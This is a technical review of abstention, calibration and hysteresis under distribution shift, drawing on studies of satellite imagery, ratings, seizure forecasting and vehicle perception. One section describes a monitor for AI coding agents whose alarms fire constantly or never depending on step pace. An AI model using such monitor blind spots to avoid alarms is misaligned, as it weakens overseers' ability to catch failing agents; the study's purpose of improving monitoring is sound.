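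*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Fifteen were pretrained and one was a baseline with random features. The researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each, using four sets of satellite and aerial images, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels. The study compares many networks under the same conditions, though not in a safety-critical deployment.

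On clear images, accuracy rose when the classifiers withheld the 10% of labels with the lowest confidence. As the corruption got stronger, this gain shrank to about zero. Abstaining slightly lowered accuracy for three encoders under sensor noise and for the random-feature baseline under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstention cannot avoid errors made with high confidence.

Part of the decline is unavoidable. If accuracy is 15% and the 10% of labels withheld are all wrong, accuracy on the rest is 15/90, or 16.7%, so even a perfect choice of which labels to withhold gains only 1.7 points. The table compares the study's results with these limits, estimated from accuracy averaged over encoders and image sets.

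| Images | Mean accuracy | Largest possible gain from withholding 10% | Average gap | Average gap in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 47% | 5.2 points | 0.148 | 0.35 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.28 |

The gap was about a quarter of its random value on clear images, half at cloud level 3 and 70% at level 5. The order became much worse under cloud but was still better than random. A better order would not have made the classifiers very useful under heavy cloud, because a classifier with 15% accuracy has to withhold at least 85% of its labels to avoid errors.

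The classifiers also had a threshold failure, because their confidence did not fall nearly as far as their accuracy. Under level 3 sensor noise, seven of the 16 had a calibration error above 0.6. The researchers tried three remedies:

- Temperature scaling, fitted on clear images, left the calibration error of encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images at 0.40 under level 3 cloud.
- Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat at that level. For one encoder, though, it reduced the error by 0.026 at level 3 and increased it by 0.027 at level 5.
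- A Gaussian process, which estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

These results concern calibration, so they do not show whether the remedies improved the order. The five averaged classifiers also shared one encoder's features, which makes this a weaker test than averaging complete networks would be.

Choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clear images would not have helped much either. The rank correlation between the encoders' calibration on clear images and their calibration under level 3 cloud was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The same correlation for accuracy was 0.39.

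Lehmann and colleagues suggest that stable features are a cause of the overconfidence. Encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images produced features that changed less under corruption than those of encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs. If the features hardly change, the confidence of the classifier on top is unlikely to fall much. But the Panopticon encoder had stable features and was the least overconfident, so stable features alone do not explain the overconfidence.

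### Missing data and drift over time

A confidence score may work for one cause of error and not for another. Doku distinguishes errors caused by too little data from errors caused by a change in circumstances, and tests the distinction on 100,000 film ratings. The confidence score was based on the number of earlier ratings. The test on new users counted the film's ratings, while the test on later ratings used the user's count or the film's, whichever was smaller.

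The table gives the root-mean-square error, in rating points, of the predicted ratings that remain after the system withholds the least certain ones. The ensemble score is the disagreement among five models.

| Share withheld | New users, rating counts | Later ratings, rating counts | Later ratings, ensemble | Later ratings, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 | 1.027 |
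| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 | 1.026 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 | 1.004 | 1.025 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 | 1.028 |

For new users, withholding more predictions steadily reduced the error. For later ratings, withholding up to 10% of predictions helped, but withholding more made the error on the rest higher than if the system had withheld none. A user with hundreds of old ratings gets a high confidence score even if their taste has changed since. The ensemble did better because its models can disagree about a prediction even when it is based on a lot of data. Adding information about how recent the ratings were also helped, but neither approach made the error fall every time the system withheld more predictions.

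These are small differences in film recommendations, so they are little help in estimating the size of the effect in a clinic. The distinction still applies there. The number of training examples may show that a disease is rare in the data, but not that the hospital has changed its scanner.

Doku also trained a classifier to predict which ratings would have unusually large errors. Its AUROC fell from 0.71 on the training data to 0.62 on later ratings. An error predictor can therefore become much less useful when conditions change, although withholding a quarter of the predictions with a related method still reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.016.

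The same paper includes a test on 10,000 hospital stays, in which a model assigned each patient to one of 12 care pathways. Accuracy was 35% overall, 86% on the most confident 8% of cases and 99% on the most confident 0.9%. The model's confidence scores ranked the cases well, but the test involved no distribution shift.

### Confidence scores for shifted inputs

Some ranking failures come from the formula for the confidence score, not from the network. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) compared scores on 84 published ImageNet classifiers. Many were much worse at ranking mistakes below correct predictions than their accuracy would suggest. Dividing each input's raw class scores by their overall size and using the largest result as the confidence score corrected this, and the improvement held under distribution shift. *Selective Classification Under Distribution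 Shifts* (Liang and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the gap between the two largest raw scores as the confidence score. Temperature scaling cannot change the resulting ranking, because it divides every gap by the same number.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the best possible score. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of input $x$ among the inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and $p_w(x)$ its density among those it labels wrongly. The best score is the likelihood ratio

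$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the label is right equal this ratio times the classifier's overall odds of being right. The overall odds are the same for every input, so ranking inputs by $s(x)$ ranks them by their chance of having a right label. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no rule that withholds the same share of right labels accepts fewer wrong ones than a threshold on $s(x)$.

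Nobody knows the two densities, so Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from labelled examples. They run the classifier on the examples and separate those it gets right from those it gets wrong. For a new input, one of their scores is

$$\log v(x) - \log u(x),$$

where $u(x)$ is the distance from its features to the nearest correctly labelled examples and $v(x)$ the distance to the nearest wrongly labelled ones. With distances of $u = 2$ and $v = 4$, the score is 0.69. With $u = 3$ and $v = 1.5$, it is −0.69, so the system is more likely to abstain. An input far from both groups, with $u = 20$ and $v = 22$, scores 0.10, which shows that this score alone does not identify unfamiliar inputs. A second version uses Mahalanobis distances to the two groups. The best results usually came from adding one of these scores to a score based on the classifier's outputs, such as the raw-score gap.

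The researchers tested CLIP, which labels an image by matching it to text descriptions, and EVA, an ordinary image classifier. The table shows the average gap divided by its value for a random order, so lower is better. Each cell lists the results for softmax, the raw-score gap, and the best combination of the raw-score gap with a distance score.

| Test images | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.542 / 0.246 / 0.187 | 0.256 / 0.161 / 0.155 |
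| ImageNet and newly collected photographs | 0.521 / 0.250 / 0.190 | 0.266 / 0.168 / 0.158 |
| ImageNet and sketches | 0.524 / 0.234 / 0.196 | 0.319 / 0.197 / 0.172 |
| ImageNet and corrupted photographs | 0.328 / 0.226 / 0.170 | 0.215 / 0.163 / 0.143 |

The better scores ranked labels almost as well with shifted images as without them, which is encouraging for abstention. Most of the improvement came from replacing softmax with the raw-score gap, which takes almost no extra computation.

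However, the improvement is about as large on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so it comes from better ranking in general rather than special resistance to shift. Because the shifted tests also include the ordinary photographs, a score can do well partly by ranking those above the shifted ones, which would not help a camera that is in fog all day. The tests measure only ranking, so they do not show whether a threshold chosen on ordinary images would still work under shift.

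The gains were much smaller on text. On shifted Amazon reviews, softmax scored 0.401, the best combination 0.387 and the raw-score gap 0.410, where lower is better. The method also needs labelled examples. With 10% of the labelled ImageNet examples, the combination for CLIP scored 0.200 on ordinary photographs, close to its score with all of them. With 0.1%, it scored 0.245, no better than the raw-score gap alone.

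*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trains the score on examples of shift. Language models choose among listed options, and a small model predicts their errors from signals such as the spread of the probabilities, the gap between the top two options and the number of options. The small model learns from ordinary data and from two shifted data sets that do not appear in the tests. The researchers set certified thresholds in the same way for each score, with a 10% limit on selective risk. Under unseen shifts, the trained score exceeded the limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the language model, compared with 5 to 15 when the highest probability was used as the score. A score can stay within the limit by accepting fewer answers, so a designer has to compare coverage as well.

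Saeed and colleagues left the distance from familiar data out of the score because it predicted errors under some shifts but not others.

### The abstention rate as a warning

A system can count how often it abstains without knowing any true labels. If scores fall in new conditions, the count rises, which makes it a cheap warning of shift. For $n$ independent inputs and a normal abstention rate of $p$, the rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of

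$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a classifier normally abstains on 10% of inputs, the standard error of its abstention rate over 1,000 independent inputs is 0.95 percentage points, so a rise to 13% is unlikely to be chance. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so a car needs a longer record to detect the same rise.

Ortiz argues that the abstention rate is a poor warning because it rose only modestly when frames were missing, from 36.3% to 46.3% on 300 questions, though that is a rise of 3.6 standard deviations. The questions about what the video shows support the argument better, because their abstention rate stayed at 19% while the number of errors nearly doubled.

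The abstention rate does not reveal errors made with high confidence. In both invented fog examples, the system abstains on two of eight images, the same number as in clear air. In a severe case from the satellite study, the encoder TerraMind had a calibration error of 0.83 under level 3 sensor noise. If this was all overconfidence, the average confidence was at least 0.83 and the accuracy at most 17%. A threshold of 0.8 could then have accepted most of the labels, nearly all of them wrong.

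The abstention rate can also rise when the classifier is working as intended, for example when a clinic starts to receive more difficult scans and the classifier abstains on exactly those. The clinic may then need more reviewers, but not a new threshold.

Label shift can also leave the abstention rate unchanged, because the members of each class look the same as before. Saeed and colleagues detect it by counting the predicted labels. In each window of 50 inputs, they compare the number of times each label occurs with the number expected, using the statistic

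$$\chi^2 = \sum_k \frac{(O_k - E_k)^2}{E_k},$$

where $O_k$ is the observed count for label $k$ and $E_k$ the expected count. If four labels are normally equally common, each should occur 12.5 times. Counts of 25, 12, 8 and 5 give a value of 18.6, whereas chance alone exceeds 7.8 in only about 5% of single windows. The researchers set the alarm level by simulation, so that at most 5% of streams without a shift caused a false alarm. The test detected 95% to 99% of the changes in class frequency that detectors based on confidence or features missed. It cannot detect a shift that leaves the mix of predicted labels the same.

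*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead monitors disagreement between models. It aims to raise an alarm when a shift makes the classifier worse and to ignore harmless changes in the inputs, which cause false alarms in many other detectors. The paper proves that its method can do this from a limited number of unlabelled inputs, under certain assumptions about the shift. For video, Ortiz recommends monitoring the inputs directly, for example by counting the frames that arrive.

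A small audit of accepted labels can find errors that these signals miss. Suppose selective risk is normally 2%, and a person checks 100 randomly chosen accepted labels and raises an alarm if six or more are wrong. The chance of an alarm is less than 2% if the risk is still 2%, and 94% if it has risen to 10%. The scores of the wrong labels can then help identify what failed. If most are just above the threshold, raising the threshold may be enough, but if they are spread evenly up to the highest scores, the system needs a better score or a better classifier.

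## What distribution shift does to hysteresis and held states

Designers choose hysteresis settings to suit a particular error rate, typical error duration and frame rate. A distribution shift can change all three while the settings stay the same.

### Old settings on new inputs

The waiting-time formula for several frames in a row still applies after a shift, but with new probabilities. The table assumes independent frames. Its last column uses eight frames in a row, the fewest that make false alarms at least as rare as before the shift.

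| | Before, 3 frames | After, 3 frames | After, 8 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per frame | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Frames between false alarms | 8,420 | 51 | 21,772 |
| Hit rate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean detection delay | 3.7 frames | 14 frames | 510 frames |

At 30 frames a second, the time between false alarms falls from 4.7 minutes to 1.7 seconds. Waiting for eight frames prevents most false alarms, but the system then takes 17 seconds on average to detect a real object.

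Drift can also leave a system with two thresholds stuck in one state. Suppose an alarm has a chance $a$ of 0.001 per frame of starting and a chance $b$ of 0.1 of ending, so that it is on about 1% of the time. Dirt on the lens then raises every score by 1.8 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, the two chances swap, and the alarm is on for

$$\frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.001} = 99\%$$

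of the time. The switching rate, $2ab/(a+b)$, is the same as before, about one switch every 500 frames. An engineer who monitors only flicker would notice nothing.

### Errors that last

A shift often makes errors last longer as well as making them more common. Fog, for example, can cover a whole drive.

In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) describe a car that a tracker is 99.9% sure exists, until the detector misses it three times in a row. If the detector misses 5% of the time and each miss is independent, the probability that the car exists falls to 11%. If misses tend to persist, it falls only to 87.5%, because one cause can explain all three. Motro and Ghosh added this persistence to a tracker, and it performed better with each of three detectors. The tracker still needs a realistic estimate of how long misses last, and distribution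 shift can change their duration too.

Voting over many frames relies on errors being brief. *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (2025) uses a majority vote over 50 frames, on the grounds that blur, occlusion and poor light often affect only isolated frames. With two classes and independent errors in 30% of frames, this vote is wrong about 0.1% of the time. If the classifier instead gets every frame wrong in 30% of scenes, the vote is also wrong in 30% of scenes. If a shift raises the independent error rate to 60%, the vote is wrong about 90% of the time, which is worse than using a single frame.

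Long errors also matter more for safety. In the simulated driving tests of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), detecting the vehicle ahead more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

A lock can make a lasting error permanent. Edge-TSR, the traffic-sign reader built by Mishra and colleagues, labelled a decorative blue board as a direction sign with 89% confidence, well above the 60% required to lock a label. If the label locks at that confidence, another label must have an average confidence above 94% to replace it. The lock also ignores "unknown" readings, so the system keeps the wrong label even if the classifier starts to abstain as the car gets closer.

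### Tests of smoothing under shift

There is little direct evidence on how distribution shift affects hysteresis and held states. A good test would run the same classifier with and without smoothing, on both familiar and shifted data, but few studies do this.

Mishra and colleagues chose the lock's settings on the city video, then kept all settings the same for their other videos. Accuracy was 75% in the city, 69% in rain and 62% on unlit rural roads. In rain, average precision fell from 75% to 54%, while average recall stayed at about 72%. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the lock kept correct labels in place when rain lowered the classifier's confidence. But they tested the system without the lock only on the city video, so we can't tell whether the lock helped or harmed accuracy in rain.

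*Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting* (Dana and Ahmed, 2026) tests a counting rule on new patients. The system raises an alarm when four of the last seven EEG windows look like the lead-up to a seizure, then stays silent for 30 minutes. The results for new patients are averages over 20 people.

| Data | Seizures caught | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning data | 93% | 0.95 |
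| New patients, same settings | 74% | 1.24 |
| New patients, threshold chosen with their own labels | 61% | 0.95 |

The system caught fewer seizures and raised more false alarms on new patients. The change of patients may not explain the whole drop in performance. The tuning data overlapped with the data used to train some of the models, which probably made the results in the first row too optimistic.

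Across all 24 patients, the system caught 97 of 141 seizures. Dana and Ahmed calculate that random alarms at the same rates would have caught about 60, but their calculation leaves out the 30-minute silence, which spreads alarms out so that they cover more of the recording. With the silence included, random alarms would catch about 84, much closer to the system's 97. The model ranked individual eight-second windows no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49.

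The system raised no alarms for one patient and missed all ten of that patient's seizures. The 20-patient averages exclude this patient. A clinic that tracked only false alarms would have rated this as its best result because there were none.

*PySeizure* (Chybowski, Abdullateef and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the ideal test. It evaluates a system that detects seizures in progress, with and without smoothing. Smoothing raised the AUROC from 0.904 to 0.913 on recordings from the hospital that supplied the training data. On another hospital's recordings, the AUROC rose only from 0.615 to 0.619, so smoothing recovered almost none of the performance lost between hospitals. These gains may be too high, because the smoothing, as the paper describes it, uses the true labels to decide which errors to correct.

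*Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025) uses an on-delay and an off-delay in a warning system for pedestrians. On real camera data, the delays improved the warnings considerably when people had labeled the objects by hand, but only slightly when the software detected them. Noisy distance estimates made the software split one object into two or swap the identities of objects, and delays that count frames for each object cannot work well if those identities keep changing.

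Smoothing helps on some ordinary test sets. In *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026), combining labels along each animal's track raised the F1 score by up to 5%, 3.1% and 2% on three data sets. These results support smoothing in general, but they aren't broken down by familiar and shifted conditions.

In all these tests, it matters whether performance is scored by sample or by alarm. Andrade, Teixeira and Pinto (2024), in *On the performance of seizure prediction machine learning methods across different databases*, ran one seizure-prediction method on four databases and found that its performance varied. They also note that scores for individual samples often look better than scores for alarms, which are what a patient receives.

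### When the pace changes

The same inputs can also arrive at a different speed. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) studied a monitor for AI agents that fix software bugs. The monitor keeps a "frustration" score, which rises after events such as errors and decays with a half-life of 150 seconds. It raises an alarm at every step where the score is at least 0.7.

Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs with different intervals between steps. The table also includes a rule with hysteresis, which raises an alarm when the score crosses 0.7 and cannot raise another until the score falls below 0.5.

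| Seconds between steps | Runs that reached 0.7 | Median alarms per run | Median with hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 16 | 1 |
| 15 | 14 of 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 30 | 5 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The agents' actions were identical in every row. At one second per step, the alarm was on almost constantly after it first started, and at 150 seconds per step it never started.

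A simpler monitor from the same study explains why. It adds 0.15 for each error and has the same half-life. If every step is an error, the score levels off at

$$\frac{0.15}{1 - 2^{-\Delta t/150}},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the number of seconds between steps. At 60 seconds this is 0.62, so the alarm cannot sound even if the agent does nothing but fail. At one second the formula gives about 32, so the score soon reaches its cap of 1.

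Modgil recommends the rule with hysteresis because it raised at most three alarms per run at any pace. The rule prevents constant alarms, but it is as silent as the original rule when steps are slow. A third monitor counted errors per step, regardless of elapsed time. It raised the same 26 alarms at every interval, which is too many even though pace did not affect them.

In five live runs with a small, fast model, the median interval was 1.5 seconds, well within the range where alarms are constant. Modgil did not measure slower settings, such as agents that wait for human approval.

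Counting frames has the opposite weakness, because the same count takes longer when frames arrive more slowly. Edge-TSR processed about 32 frames a second on recorded video but only 16 in a moving car. It classifies every third frame, so three matching readings took about half a second on the road. At the trial's top speed of 71 km/h, the car travels 11 metres in that time. When Mishra and colleagues classified only every 30th frame, the F1 score fell from 81% to 29%, partly because the tracker lost signs between readings and the five-reading window filled too slowly.

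A designer can set a minimum number of readings and a time limit for collecting them. If too few arrive in time, the output should be undetermined.

### Decisions that are out of date

A decision that was right when the system made it can be wrong by the time the system uses it. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studied this in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. In each, a checker approves or rejects a proposed action, and the system keeps changing while it waits for the answer. If the system updates every quarter of a second, a two-second wait leaves the approval eight steps old.

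In one experiment, rechecking the same proposed action eight steps later gave a different verdict in 5.3% to 48.4% of cases, depending on the system. Some verdicts changed from "reject" to "approve", where keeping the old verdict would miss an opportunity but wouldn't be dangerous. Among actions that were acceptable when first approved, 3.4% to 24.7% had become unacceptable by the second check.

Their remedy gives each approval an expiry time, estimated as

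$$\frac{\text{distance from the limit}}{\text{average recent change per step}}.$$

Suppose packet loss, the share of messages that a network loses, must stay at or below 10%. It is now 6% and has been changing by 0.4 points per step. The approval lasts ten steps, so the system can still use it eight steps from now. If packet loss had been changing by 0.8 points per step, the approval would last only five steps, and the system would use a fallback action at step eight.

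This rule cut the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. It can still fail after a sudden change, because the latest change makes up only a tenth of the average. If packet loss jumps from 6% to 8% in one step, the average change rises only from 0.4 to 0.56 points. The approval still lasts three steps, but packet loss passes the limit in two if it keeps rising at the new rate.

Shraga and colleagues measured how the rule affected average reward in one system, the sensor network. The average was −960 both with the rule and with no expiry, but −1,200 with a fixed deadline. The main tests used a perfect checker to isolate the effect of delay. In a separate test with four language models as checkers, 11.5% to 36.8% of approvals were invalid when used, including those that were wrong from the start.

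A faster checker would not always help. In the sensor network, nearly half the verdicts had changed after one step, and that share barely rose after that.

### Time limits on held states

A held label also becomes less reliable the longer it is held. Suppose green lights last 30 seconds and a lorry hides one at a random moment while it is green. The chance that the light has changed after $t$ seconds is $t/30$, so a car can hold "green" for 0.3 seconds at a 1% risk of being wrong. In a city where green lights last 10 seconds, the same time limit gives a 3% risk. The right limit therefore depends on local conditions.

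What a system does when a hold expires matters as much as how long the hold lasts. Salvi and colleagues describe a tracker that drops a car after nine missed detections in a row, when five more misses would lead to a crash. Nine misses in a row would occur about once in a billion frames if the detector missed 10% of frames independently. But if each miss has a 95% chance of being followed by another, 66% of runs of misses reach nine frames, and 77% of those reach 14. The tracker should therefore report "undetermined" rather than an empty road when it can no longer confirm the car.

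*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a system that rereads its camera until a reading passes a check, and aborts or enters a fail-safe state after a set number of failures. If readings are independent, 90% pass, and the limit is three failures, the system gives up on 0.1% of attempts. If a shift lowers the pass rate to 50%, it gives up on 12.5%, or more if failures tend to occur together. The system is more cautious in bad conditions, but it may also stop too often to be usable.

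A time limit does nothing about a confident error that recurs in every frame, because each new reading renews the held state.

### Raw scores, new settings and other sensors

Logging the scores that enter the hysteresis step can reveal problems that a steady output hides. In the dirty-lens example, the switching rate stayed the same, but the average score rose by 1.8 standard deviations, which would be obvious in a log. Engineers can also count how often the classifier's label for a frame differs from the held label. A rise in that count means the hysteresis is suppressing more disagreement. Neither measure detects a classifier that is consistently wrong but produces normal-looking scores.

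Retuning the thresholds and delays on data from the new conditions can restore the intended false-alarm rate. A seizure-prediction study described in *The performance evaluation of the state-of-the-art EEG-based seizure prediction models* reset its alarm threshold every seven days, using the previous week's results, over periods of 169 to 364 days. It reached a sensitivity of 84%, but that figure alone does not show how much the resets contributed. *Removing artefacts and periodically retraining improve performance of neural network-based seizure prediction* retrains the model itself.

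Retuning requires true labels, which are easier to get for seizures than for traffic lights. It also requires enough data. To measure a false-alarm rate of one every 4.7 minutes to within about 20%, an engineer needs about 25 false alarms, which takes about two hours of recordings without a real event. Retuning cannot make a poor classifier good, as Dana and Ahmed's test with the new patients' own labels showed.

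The system needs a second source of information to detect errors that last. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) lists comparison over time and redundancy as separate ways to detect errors. Comparison over time cannot expose an error that stays the same, but a second sensor may. For example, if a car's camera and radar normally disagree for less than half a second at a time, a monitor could raise an alarm after a full second of disagreement. The monitor should take its input directly from the sensors, because a held label may conceal the disagreement. It cannot identify which sensor is wrong, so the car should treat the object as undetermined and slow down while it still has room to brake.

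This test fails when both sources make the same mistake. In the simulations reported in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), denser fog consistently reduced the performance of a whole ensemble of models. Sensors that work in different ways are less likely to fail together, but they can still share a blocked view or a faulty map.

Some lasting errors are tied to a place. *Failing to Learn* (2017) used a separate classifier to find cars that a detector had probably missed, and mapped these misses to show where they clustered. A company could use such a map to find junctions where its cars repeatedly make the same mistake. Each car passes the junction in a few seconds and may give a steady output, so the pattern appears only when engineers combine records from many trips.
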